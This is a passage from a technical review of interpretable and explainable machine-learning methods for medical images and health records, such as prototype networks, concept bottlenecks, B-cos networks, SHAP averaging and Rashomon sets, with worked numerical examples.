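A prototype starts as a list of random numbers. Training then matches it to a patch of a real image in three stages, which developers can repeat. First, the algorithm adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patch close to any prototype of another class. Second, in a step called projection, it replaces each prototype with the numbers the network computes for the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Developers can then display that patch to show what the prototype represents. Third, the algorithm refits the final weights and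 pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a wren".

Projection alters the model, but Chen, Li and colleagues prove that predictions that were correct and confident stay the same if the prototypes move only slightly. Some later designs omit projection. In *PIME* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a network that diagnoses brain disorders from scans, the prototypes remain learned lists of numbers that don't correspond to actual patients. The software runs a search after training to find which brain regions matter, so that part of the explanation is post-hoc.

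*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third depends on the convolutional layers, which are as opaque as in any other network. These layers determine which patches count as close, so a radiologist who sees two matched patches cannot tell whether they match in shape, texture or brightness.

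### Prototypes for mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to breast masses. The network classifies the margin of a mass as circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it), then uses only the three margin scores to predict whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists describe margins in the same terms, and spiculation is a typical sign of cancer.

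They first tried ProtoPNet unchanged. It was accurate on validation images, but its similarity maps showed that it was using parts of the image with no medical relevance. As with the asthma curve, the built-in explanation exposed a bad rule but did not stop the model from learning it. To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and a new term in the training loss penalised prototypes that matched anything outside the marked area. The network also averages the nine highest similarities in a grid of 196 cells, instead of keeping only the highest, because a feature such as spikes can appear at several places around a mass.

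After these changes, 94% of the most strongly matching pixels lay within the mass, compared with 51% for the original ProtoPNet. Within the narrower area that the radiologist had marked, the share rose from 24% to 41%. For an ordinary network explained with Grad-CAM, 45% of the highlighted pixels lay within the mass. That figure is harder to interpret, because the error could lie in either the network or the heatmap.

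The final network has 11 prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. Its published rule for malignancy is

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

and the probability of cancer is σ((score − 155)/100), where σ is the logistic function. In the following example the similarities are invented. Each margin score is the total similarity to its own prototypes minus the total similarity to all the others, which is how the weights stand before the training refines them.

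| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to circumscribed prototypes | 2 | 12 |
| Similarity to indistinct prototypes | 4 | 4 |
| Similarity to spiculated prototypes | 12 | 2 |
| Circumscribed score | −14 | 6 |
| Indistinct score | −10 | −10 |
| Spiculated score | 6 | −14 |
| Malignancy score | 360 | −80 |
| Probability of cancer | 89% | 9% |

Every step between the similarities and the final logistic function is linear, so the steps can be combined into one formula. With these weights, the malignancy score is 32 times the spiculated similarity minus 12 times the circumscribed similarity, and the indistinct similarity cancels out. This formula holds for every patient, so a radiologist could dispute it without looking at any cases.

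The network uses the same convolutional layers, 11 prototypes and weights for every patient, but recomputes the similarities and their locations for each image. Both patients in the table would probably have a biopsy, since doctors recommend one whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 2%. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a probability alone would rarely change what a doctor does, and that the description of the margin is more useful.

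### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype shows a radiologist an example but does not name the feature that matters to the prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used named findings instead in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network, g, takes a knee X-ray, x, and estimates ten findings that radiologists grade, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. A second network, f, takes those ten numbers and predicts the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The complete prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the predicted grade only through the ten findings.

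Developers can convert almost any image network in this way by shrinking one layer to ten units and adding a term to the training objective that rewards each unit for matching the radiologists' grade for its finding. Experts must label the findings in the training images, which is expensive, but they don't need to do so for new patients.

Suppose that f is a simple formula in which each finding has a grade from 0 to 3:

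severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs + 0.1 × calcification

For one X-ray, g estimates narrowing at 1, spurs at 2 and calcification at 1. The severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.9, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes spurs from 2 to 0. The severity falls to 0.9, which rounds to grade 1. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this one, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

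The correction works only because the network computes the diagnosis from the findings alone. Some networks predict the findings alongside the diagnosis, so the radiologist could delete the spur without changing the grade. Others use both the findings and the image in the last step, so the pixels that suggested a spur could still affect the diagnosis after the correction.

Like the curves of an additive model, these corrections do not show causal effects. In an example from Koh and colleagues, entering the true amount of swelling would improve the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

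The two networks can be trained in three ways, and the choice affects what the findings mean:

- **Independent:** f learns from the radiologists' own grades, and g learns separately to estimate them. When the model is in use, f receives g's imperfect estimates, which it never saw in training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's estimates, so it can allow for g's usual errors.
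- **Joint:** both learn at once, and a setting λ determines how much it matters that g matches the radiologists. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network.

With joint training, the unit labelled "bone spurs" can come to encode other information that helps predict the grade. A later section discusses this problem, known as concept leakage.

Both networks are the same for every patient, and only the estimated findings differ. If f is linear, as in the example, its weights are as general an explanation as the curves of an additive model. For the knee X-rays, however, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for f. A reader cannot work out its rule from the weights, but with only ten findings as inputs, can easily change one and see how the output changes. The step from the image to the findings is opaque in either case.

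Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, made the second step simpler still. For each diagnosis, their model learns one template that lists which findings should be present (1) and which absent (0). It then chooses the diagnosis whose template is closest to the patient's estimated findings. In their example with eight findings, the calculation is:

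| Finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to a distance of 1.4, and more than a third of it comes from finding 7, which should have been absent. The template describes the disease for all patients, and the differences show how this patient departs from it. The model can also return no answer if a patient is too far from every template, using a cut-off that developers set on patients with known diagnoses. The explanation is clear, but every finding counts equally, and a template cannot express a rule such as "either streaks or a blue-white veil".

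### B-cos networks

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks both leave an opaque network between the pixels and the readable part. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, closed this gap by changing the unit from which developers build the layers. An ordinary unit starts from the weighted sum w·x, where x stands for its inputs and w for its weights. A B-cos unit scales its weights to a total length of 1 and computes

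(w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

If the inputs and weights are drawn as arrows, the cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The developer chooses the number B. Setting it to 1 gives a plain weighted sum, and a larger B reduces the output more sharply when the inputs and weights do not line up. The network therefore needs weights that resemble patterns in the images of a class to give that class a high score, and training pushes the weights towards those patterns.

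For any one image, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit computes a weighted sum with weights |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) × w. A stack of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. *COMIX* (2025), which also uses prototypes, describes how the layers of a B-cos network therefore collapse into a single transformation. This transformation is a table of weights, W(x), and the score for a disease is exactly the sum of each pixel value times its weight.

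Take a single unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, which receives the brightness of a lung nodule's centre and of its rim:

| | Patient 1: x = (0.6, 0.8) | Patient 2: x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| w·x | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cosine | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Output | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Weights for this image | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 0.48) |
| Contributions (centre, rim) | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.36, 0 |

In both columns the contributions add up to the output, so each explanation is exact, but only for its own image. Applying patient 1's weights to patient 2 would give 0.6, not 0.36. The weights also don't predict how the output would respond to a change in the image. According to the weights in the table, raising the brightness of patient 2's rim from 0 to 0.1 should add 0.048, but it actually adds 0.10 because the weights change with the image. RETAIN's contributions had the same limitation.

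Many ordinary networks, including any whose units turn negative sums into zero, also reduce to a weighted sum plus a constant for each image. These weights usually look like noise, so the main advance of B-cos networks is that people can recognise something in their weights. Böhle and colleagues built B-cos versions of several standard networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the method to transformers, a newer type of image network.

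B-cos networks need no labelled findings, so they take less work to apply to medical images than a concept bottleneck, but their explanations don't name any findings. All patients share the weights inside the units, but nobody can read a rule about a disease from those weights. The table W(x) is readable, but it changes with every image. Of the three families, B-cos networks give the most complete explanation of a single prediction and the least information that applies to patients in general.

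### Published criteria, graphs of findings and measuring tools

In several systems from 2026, the readable part is designed to be closer to how doctors diagnose. *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) takes its concepts from established diagnostic schemes. For skin lesions, it uses five criteria based on the ABCD rule, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and variation in colour. For breast ultrasound, it uses five based on BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary of breast radiologists, and for diabetic eye disease, it uses five that follow the ETDRS grading scheme.

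Each criterion has a learned query, the same for all patients, which picks out the relevant regions of an image and summarises them in a list of numbers. The model then lets the criteria influence one another and estimates an uncertainty u for each. It weights each criterion's contribution to the diagnosis in proportion to e⁻ᵘ, so a criterion's importance can vary between patients. If hair hides the border of a mole, for example, the border might have an uncertainty of 1.6 while the other four criteria have 0.2. The border would then receive 6% of the weight and the others 24% each, whereas equal uncertainties would give each criterion 20%.

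No doctor labelled the training images for asymmetry or any other criterion. Each list of numbers gets its criterion's name from a training term that pulls the list towards a short text, such as "irregular, asymmetric border with notching", and away from the texts for other criteria. Because the term does this for every image, including those with smooth borders, it can teach the model which list concerns borders, but not whether a particular border is irregular. A dermatologist also has no single number to correct, whereas a radiologist using a concept bottleneck does.

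Khan and colleagues found that replacing the criteria with one summary of the whole image lowered the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 87.0% to 83.6%. This suggests that dividing the evidence into criteria is useful, but the criteria could help even if they don't represent what their names imply. The researchers' plans for future work include using criteria that experts have validated.

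In *DCG-Net*, Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues (2026) use labelled findings, including 22 for skin disease, and add a graph of how the findings relate. They argue that doctors reason from combinations of the findings' values. Among white blood cells, for example, a large cell with a relatively small nucleus suggests a monocyte, while a small cell with a relatively large nucleus suggests a lymphocyte. Each node in the graph is therefore a finding with a particular value, such as "scale: present".

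The model sets each link's initial strength by how often two findings appear together in the training images. Suppose that scale appears in 20% of images, redness in 30% and both in 12%. By chance, both would appear in 6%, so the pair is twice as common as expected and the link starts at log 2, or 0.69. Pairs that are no more common than chance start at zero. Training multiplies each link by a learned positive factor, which can strengthen or weaken a link but can't change one that starts at zero. The model keeps the strongest links and uses them to update each finding based on its neighbours, and then a linear layer makes the diagnosis. Without the graph, accuracy on skin disease fell from 83.44% to 81.66%.

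The graph is the same for every patient, and a dermatologist can inspect which findings it links. It also reflects the mix of diseases at the clinics that supplied the images, which may be unusual. The explanation has a gap because Dagnaw and colleagues train and test the estimated findings before the graph updates them, but the diagnosis depends on the updated versions. Each updated finding is also a long list of numbers, which can hold information that the finding's name does not cover.

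A graph can even have no effect on the predictions. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, combined prototypes for chest X-ray findings with a graph of how often the findings occur together. On a tuberculosis dataset, their model's F1 score was 13.8 points higher than that of a similar prototype network without the graph. However, they report that the graph, as implemented, does not affect the model's output after training. In one comparison, a generic small network of the same size, with no graph, achieved about 69% of the gain. They attribute the improvement to the extra flexibility of the last layers. A clinician who saw the graph beside a prediction could not have known that the graph had no effect on it.

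GRAPE's more distinctive feature is that it checks the doctor's labels. In some prototype systems, a doctor can draw a box on the X-ray and name the finding inside it, and the model adjusts. GRAPE first computes the average similarity between the boxed area and the prototypes for each finding. If the doctor writes "active tuberculosis", which has a similarity of 0.42, but old, healed tuberculosis has 0.51, the model issues a warning because the difference exceeds the limit of 0.05. Khanbayov and colleagues simulated mistakes by giving boxes the wrong label. With an additional filter for ambiguous areas, the check caught 85% of them and raised false alarms on 16.4% of correct boxes. With false alarms limited to 3.4%, it caught only 44.5%. No doctors took part, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the check would catch doctors' actual mistakes.

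Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, replaced learned concepts with measurements. Their system has 12 tools. Five map features of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample, such as their outlines, positions and types. The other seven analyse skin images, including one that outlines the lesion and one that marks black, blue-grey and white areas by fixed colour rules. For each image, a model that processes both text and images selects three tools, and another network combines their maps into a prediction.

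The tools stay fixed while the network that combines their maps learns, so training for the diagnosis cannot change what "nucleus outline" means, as joint training can in a concept bottleneck. The maps also preserve each feature's location, which a single number per finding would lose. Liu and colleagues tested whether the system used the nuclei by deleting them at random from the maps of lymph node tissue. The more nuclei they deleted, the more samples the system classified as normal, as one would expect if it treats crowded nuclei as a sign of cancer. That network is still opaque, so a pathologist can check the measurements but not the rule that connects them to the diagnosis.

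The tools and the combining network are the same for all patients, but the three tools selected can differ, so two patients with the same disease can receive explanations based on different features. Tailoring the selection to each patient seems to improve performance little. When Liu and colleagues selected the three tools at random, performance changed by at most 1.5 points on all three of their tasks and was slightly better on one. Using every tool suited to the type of image lowered performance by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and it would have given all patients explanations based on the same features.

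## The case for making explanations of opaque models general

Developers can only build an explanation into a model before they train it, and hospitals will go on using accurate networks that were built without one. A readable design may also become unreadable when the data has many inputs. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, predicted acute kidney injury with a recurrent network that takes in 70,770 inputs for every hour of a hospital stay. A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 plots in an afternoon, but not 70,770 curves.

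The people responsible for such a network still need to know how it behaves in general. A clinician would like to know that it overreacts to a common drug before meeting a patient who takes it, and a regulator approves a model for all patients at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of known and foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, and count unstable explanations among these. On this view, developers should keep post-hoc explanations but make them hold across patients and training runs.

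Rudin's objection still applies, because a general explanation of an opaque network can be as wrong as a local one. But developers can at least try to refute a general claim, such as "more urea never lowers the score", on thousands of patients before anyone relies on it.

### Averaging over patients

The simplest way to generalise is to compute local attributions for many patients and average them. With SHAP, the usual formula for the global importance of input j is

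Iⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|

where φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input's Shapley value for patient i and N is the number of patients. Without the absolute values, a drug that adds 1 point for half the patients and subtracts 1 point for the rest would have an importance of zero. With them, the drug ranks high, but the chart no longer shows whether it raises or lowers the risk.

Mincu and colleagues averaged two kinds of attribution over all patients and hours in their test data. Occlusion removes an input and measures how much the output changes, while the gradient method uses derivatives. Even with the differences between patients averaged out, the two methods' lists of the top 15 inputs had almost nothing in common except creatinine. Occlusion ranked whether creatinine had been measured, while the gradient method ranked its value. A warming blanket ranked first in one list, and a vitamin supplement for kidney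 patients ranked first in the other.

Critics also object that averaging hides factors that matter a lot to a few patients. Suppose a drug adds 2 points to the score of the 1% of patients who take it, while age adds 0.05 points for everyone. The drug's average contribution is 0.02 points, so it ranks below age, even though it adds 40 times as much as age for the patients who take it. Developers can reduce this problem by averaging only over patients who take the drug and stating how many there are, but this works only for groups that somebody thinks to define. If the drug matters only in combination with a rare kidney disease, averaging over everyone who takes it would still dilute its effect.

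Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, list "dilution through averaging" among six problems with explanations of clinical text, but they mean averaging over altered copies of one patient's note. They trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict which patients had stayed in hospital longer than the median, and explained its predictions with LIME. LIME masks random sets of words in a note, and each word's score is in effect an average over the masked copies. In 20 notes, removing the top one or two words usually cut the model's confidence sharply, while removing words beyond the third or fourth changed little. Miok and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging blurs the effect of key words. But LIME had ranked those key words at the top, so the result is weak evidence of dilution.

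Another of their results is more relevant to averaging over patients. They pooled the ten highest-ranked words from each of the 20 notes and counted which occurred most often. The most frequent included "no", "and", "Your" and stray underscores. Such a count favours words that appear in nearly every note, so a term that decided one patient's prediction is unlikely to rank high. After the researchers filtered out trivial words, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" ranked highest. However, filtering doesn't correct the bias against rare terms, and it can remove words that matter in context, such as the "no" in "no fever".

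### Concepts for record models

Doctors usually think in terms of conditions such as infection, which no single input represents. Mincu and colleagues therefore adapted testing with concept activation vectors, a method from image recognition, to look for such conditions inside a trained network.

For each concept, they selected a group of admissions that showed it and a control group that did not. For infection, they used antibiotics as a proxy, so the first group had received an antibiotic before their kidney injury and the controls had a kidney injury but had not received an antibiotic. They matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay and deaths in hospital. Then they recorded the activations (the outputs of the network's internal units) over the 24 hours before the injury and trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction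 v in the space of activations. If the classifier did no better than one trained on shuffled labels, they concluded they had not found the concept.

The influence of a concept on a prediction is

CS = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into a risk. Suppose that a layer has only two units, that v = (0.6, 0.8), and that the derivatives of the risk with respect to the two units are 0.3 and 0.1. Then CS = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so a small shift of the activations towards the concept would raise the risk. The direction v is the same for every patient. CS varies with the patient and the hour, but researchers can average it to get a global explanation.

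| Concept | Could the classifier find it? | Influence on the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself, as a check | Yes, with high accuracy | Positive throughout |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys | Yes, with lower accuracy | Small, without a clear pattern |
| Antibiotics | Yes, with 61% to 65% accuracy | Present |
| Sex | No | Not measured |

The last row shows an advantage over attributions. Sex was not an input to the network, so no attribution method could have scored it, but the network might still have inferred it from other inputs. Mincu and colleagues caution that failing to find a direction does not prove that the network ignores sex, since the groups may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

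The positive results also need careful interpretation. For antibiotics, the classifier's accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. Shortly before kidney injury, the activations of control patients, who had not taken the anti-inflammatory drugs, were about as close to that concept's direction as those of patients who had. The direction may therefore partly represent approaching kidney injury rather than use of the drugs. Mincu and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because a researcher can keep adjusting the definition of a concept until the classifier detects it.

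### Explanations that cover a region

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) defines a logical explanation as a formula φ that guarantees the network's classification, meaning that every input that satisfies φ receives class c. At least one input must satisfy φ, but the region φ describes can have any size or shape. Unlike an average, the explanation has no exceptions within that region.

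Suppose model A from the kidney example, 1.5u + 0.5c, flags every patient with a score of at least 1. One logical explanation is "u is at least 0.5 and c is at least 0.5", because the lowest score in that region is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The condition 1.5u + 0.5c ≥ 1 is also a logical explanation, and it covers more patients, including one with u = 1 and c = 0. Model B, 0.5u + 1.5c, flags everyone who meets the first condition but gives the patient with u = 1 and c = 0 a score of only 0.5. In this example, the explanation that covers fewer patients holds for more models, though not for the third model, 2.5u − 0.5c, which gives a patient with u = 0.5 and c = 2 a score of only 0.25.

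For a real network, Kolárik and colleagues use software that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. They give it the network's equations, one patient's values, and the false claim that the network puts this patient in a different class. The software proves that these contradict one another, then extracts from the proof a weaker condition on the inputs that is still enough for the contradiction. This condition is the explanation.

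This is difficult because each unit can be active or at zero, so a single layer of 50 units has about a million billion combinations. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the number by fixing units in the state they have for the starting patient and adding that state to the explanation. For example, the earlier unit that computes u + c − 1.5 is active at visit 1, so the software would keep it active and add the condition u + c > 1.5.

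Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on data about heart-attack risk, with 13 inputs, and obesity, with 15, using networks of up to eight layers. An earlier version that fixed no units never finished within five minutes on networks deeper than four layers. Fixing all the units was generally the fastest option on the medical data. On the heart-attack networks, it also produced explanations that nearly always contained those from the methods that fixed fewer units or none, even though the added conditions might be expected to shrink the regions. The researchers suggest that the software generalises more easily when it has fewer cases to consider.

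The guarantee makes these explanations attractive for safety checks, but they are hard to read. The formulas can take up megabytes, so people need extra software to draw two-dimensional slices of the region. In practice, each explanation starts from one patient, and the size of its region does not show how many real patients fall inside it. Describing the network's behaviour for a whole disease would take many regions. They would apply only to that network, and developers would have to recompute them after retraining.

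### Averaging over retrained models

Averaging can also reduce the differences between models. Models A and B gave opposite rankings at visit 1, but their average attributions are (1, 1), so urea and creatinine rank equally. Caraker and colleagues call their version of this method DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). In its basic form, developers train M models independently, compute each input's global SHAP importance in every model, and average it across the models.

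They then check whether the models agree well enough to rank each pair of inputs. If D is the average difference in importance between two inputs and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models, they compute

Z = |D| / (s/√M)

and report a tie if Z is below 1.96. Caraker and colleagues derive the need for such ties from a theorem about correlated inputs, which a later section discusses. They recommend reporting the importance of the correlated group as a whole and calling its members interchangeable. A doctor who asks whether urea or creatinine matters more would learn that the data do not settle the question.

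As a rule, they recommend at least 25 models. Developers can also train five as a pilot and estimate the number they need from

M = 2.71 × s²/D²

which keeps the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order at about 5%. If the difference between two inputs is half as large as its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is only 0.15 times as large, developers need about 120.

That last case comes from a standard breast cancer dataset of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 samples. Two measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues compared single models, these two swapped ranks 45% of the time. Averaging ten models did not help, and with 25 the rate was still 30%. With 50 it fell to zero, but this is probably an artefact, because they had trained only 50 models and any two sets of 50 would be the same set. By their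 own formula, they would need more than twice as many.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe a fuller procedure:

1. Train 200 models with randomly chosen settings, letting each decision tree see only 10% to 50% of the inputs, so that different models come to rely on different members of a correlated group.
2. Keep the models that perform nearly as well as the best one (within 5% on real data).
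3. From these, select up to 30 that differ as much as possible in the inputs they use.
4. Compute SHAP values for each selected model on data not used in training, and average them for every patient and input.
5. For each input, divide the variation between models by the average importance, which flags the inputs whose attributions are unreliable.

They repeated the whole procedure 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting importance rankings. On the breast cancer data, stability was 0.376 when they explained only the best of 30 models, and 0.925 with DASH. Choosing the best of 200 models was no better than choosing the best of 30. Averaging models that differed only in their random seed gave 0.862, and picking 30 of the good models at random in step 3 gave 0.919. Most of the gain therefore comes from averaging independently trained models, which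 any developer can do without the more elaborate selection.

The benefit was smaller in simulated data where the inputs had curved effects and interacted. DASH raised stability from 0.811 to 0.887 when the correlation between inputs was 0.9, and made almost no difference when it was 0.5. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models learn different interactions in such data, so averaging does not cancel the differences between their SHAP values. These gains also come from boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones and so reinforces an arbitrary early choice between correlated inputs. Neural networks have no such sequence of trees, so although the arithmetic of averaging still applies, they may need a different number of models.

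DASH changes only the explanation, not the hospital's model, so the explanation can be unfaithful to that model. If the hospital uses model A, a chart that gives urea and creatinine equal rank misdescribes it. Caraker and colleagues accept this and advise people debugging a deployed model to look at its own SHAP values, together with a warning that these are unstable. The average suits a researcher who wants to know what models usually learn from the data better than a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular score.

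### Reporting the range over all good models

An average also hides how much the models disagree. Two models that both have attributions of (1, 1) give the same average as A and B. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and three colleagues proposed reporting the whole spread instead. Their method resamples the dataset many times and, for each resampled dataset, finds every good model of a certain kind, such as all small decision trees with error below a limit. It then computes an input's importance in each model and records the share of models in which that importance is below any given value.

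In the kidney example, the model 2.5u − 0.5c gives creatinine a negative weight, so creatinine does not raise the risk in every good model. A distribution also shows the share of good models in which it does. If the good models were spread evenly between that one and B, three quarters of them would give creatinine a positive weight. Donnelly and colleagues used their method to study which genes help predict viral load in people with HIV.

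Even the full set of good models can mislead if the records lack an important variable. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, extend the approach to this case. Suppose that a disease follows one rule in smokers and another in non-smokers, but that the records do not mention smoking. Each rule uses only recorded inputs, and neither needs to be the best model for the mixed population. But if each has an error of at most ε when applied to all patients, both belong to the set of models with an error of up to ε. The analyst can therefore compute an input's importance Φ in every model f in that set and report the interval

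[min Φ(f) − τ − α, max Φ(f) + τ + α]

Here α allows for the limited sample, and τ allows for the possibility that the input's importance differs between smokers and non-smokers because the two groups have different data. The analyst also has to raise the error limit somewhat to allow for chance.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this on data about reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine, using outcomes they had constructed to depend on a hidden variable. The intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of runs. However, the researchers supplied the correct values of ε and τ, which an analyst of real hospital records would have to guess.

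The conclusion can depend on this guess. In the credit data, the best model was 71% accurate, and an external risk score was important in every model with close to that accuracy. When Donnelly and colleagues included models with 68% accuracy, at least one did not rely on the score. A doctor who suspects that the records lack something important would have to consider a similarly wide set of models, and might be able to draw few firm conclusions.

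These methods also do not yet explain the opaque networks that motivated them. Listing every good model is feasible for small decision trees, and the main tests used trees with at most three questions in a row. Donnelly and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### Training networks to agree

Developers can also change the training so that explanations disagree less and there is less to average out. In 2022, Watson and two colleagues did this for health records in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations for EHR data*. They built an ensemble, a group of networks that make a joint prediction, and trained its members to give consistent explanations as well as accurate predictions.

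Across six datasets and tasks, their measure of consistency rose by 124% on average. The largest gain was 315%, on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records. But consistency there rose only from 0.024 to 0.101, while the same method reached 0.445 on a breast cancer dataset. The percentage is large mainly because the starting value was close to zero, and the explanations for hospital records remained mostly inconsistent.

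Agreement between the members is also not evidence that their explanation is right. If training rewards members for giving the same explanation, they could all come to rely on urea, even though a model based on creatinine would predict equally well. The explanation would then be stable because the developers had, in effect, made the same arbitrary choice for every member.

### Concepts shared between architectures

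All the methods so far for comparing models require the models to have the same inputs, such as urea and creatinine. Comparing the internal concepts of two networks is harder because a concept direction like Mincu and colleagues' lies in the space of one network's activations. Another network may have a different number of units, or use its units for different things.

Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, create a common list of concepts for several networks. An ordinary sparse autoencoder converts one network's activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Because only a few numbers are non-zero for any image, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a colour or an object part. In the universal version, every network has its own encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ,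 but all of them use the same list. At each training step, the software encodes the activations Aᵢ of one network and tries to reconstruct those of every network from the result, which means reducing

Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Dⱼ(Eᵢ(Aᵢ))‖²

An entry in the list therefore reduces the error most if it represents something all the networks detect. Thasarathan and colleagues found shared concepts in three image networks trained in different ways. SPARC, a related method from the same year, forces the networks to use the same entries for the same image.

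Both groups tested their methods on everyday photographs. Neither examined a network for X-rays, tissue samples or patient records, so it is not yet known whether networks trained at different hospitals share concepts that a radiologist would recognise.

Even if they do, models can share a concept without sharing an explanation. Models A and B both use urea and creatinine but differ in which they weight more heavily. A list that favours common concepts may also leave out those that only one network has learned. If only one of three chest X-ray networks uses drains to detect collapsed lungs, the list might omit drains because that concept does little to help reconstruct the other two networks.

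## The case for patient-specific explanations and the case for validation instead

Some researchers reject the aim of making explanations vary less. One group argues that explanations should differ between patients because patients differ. Another argues that explanations, whether general or individual, are a poor reason for a doctor to trust a prediction, and that developers should test the network thoroughly instead.

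### Explanations as fingerprints

*A Survey on Medical Explainable AI (XAI)* (Sheu and Pardeshi, 2022) states the demand for individual explanations most bluntly. If many patients receive similar explanations, it says, "the generalization is not acceptable" for treatment. It argues that a system should explain each case distinctly because hospital staff need to know how severely a particular patient is affected, and whether the evidence lies in the vital signs, the X-ray or the laboratory tests. The survey also calls for repeated evaluations of the same patient to be consistent.

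The survey offers no experiment to support the demand that every patient's explanation be distinct, and the demand is too strong as a general rule. If ten patients have failing kidneys and all ten have high creatinine, correct explanations will be much the same for all of them. Developers required to make every explanation distinct could do so most easily by adding noise. A more defensible requirement is that a method be able to give different explanations when the reasons differ.

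Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried to show that the reasons do differ between patients in Alzheimer's disease. (Böhle later led the work on B-cos networks.) They trained a convolutional network to tell brain scans of people with Alzheimer's from scans of healthy people, and it correctly classified 88% of 172 test scans from 60 people. They made a heatmap for each scan with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's score for Alzheimer's and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, so the total stays the same in every layer. In the version they preferred, only inputs that raised a unit's sum receive a share. For example, if a unit holds 0.9 of the score and received +2, +1 and −1 from three other units, those three receive 0.6,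 0.3 and 0.

Böhle and colleagues argue that a relevance map shows doctors what indicates Alzheimer's in a particular patient. A map based on derivatives shows which changes to the scan would alter the result most. In their tests, the derivative maps looked similar for patients and healthy people, while the relevance maps showed far more relevance in patients and varied more among them.

Böhle and colleagues called each patient's pattern of relevance across brain areas an individual fingerprint. They showed this with two patients whom the network classified as having Alzheimer's with a score above 90%. The relevance for patient B was mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory that typically shrinks in Alzheimer's, while for patient A it was mostly in frontal areas and an upper part of the temporal lobe. They suggest that such differences might reflect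 stages or subtypes of the disease. If so, a single map for "Alzheimer's" could be inaccurate for both patients.

However, the researchers chose A and B because their patterns were the most dissimilar of any two patients classified with that much confidence, so the pair doesn't show how much the maps usually differ. Across the whole group, a lot of the relevance still fell in the temporal lobe.

The correlation with anatomy is better evidence. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance in that region, with a correlation of −0.56. The correlation for the derivative maps was 0.10 and not significant. The relevance maps therefore partly reflect a real difference between patients, although hippocampal size accounts for only about a third of the variation in relevance.

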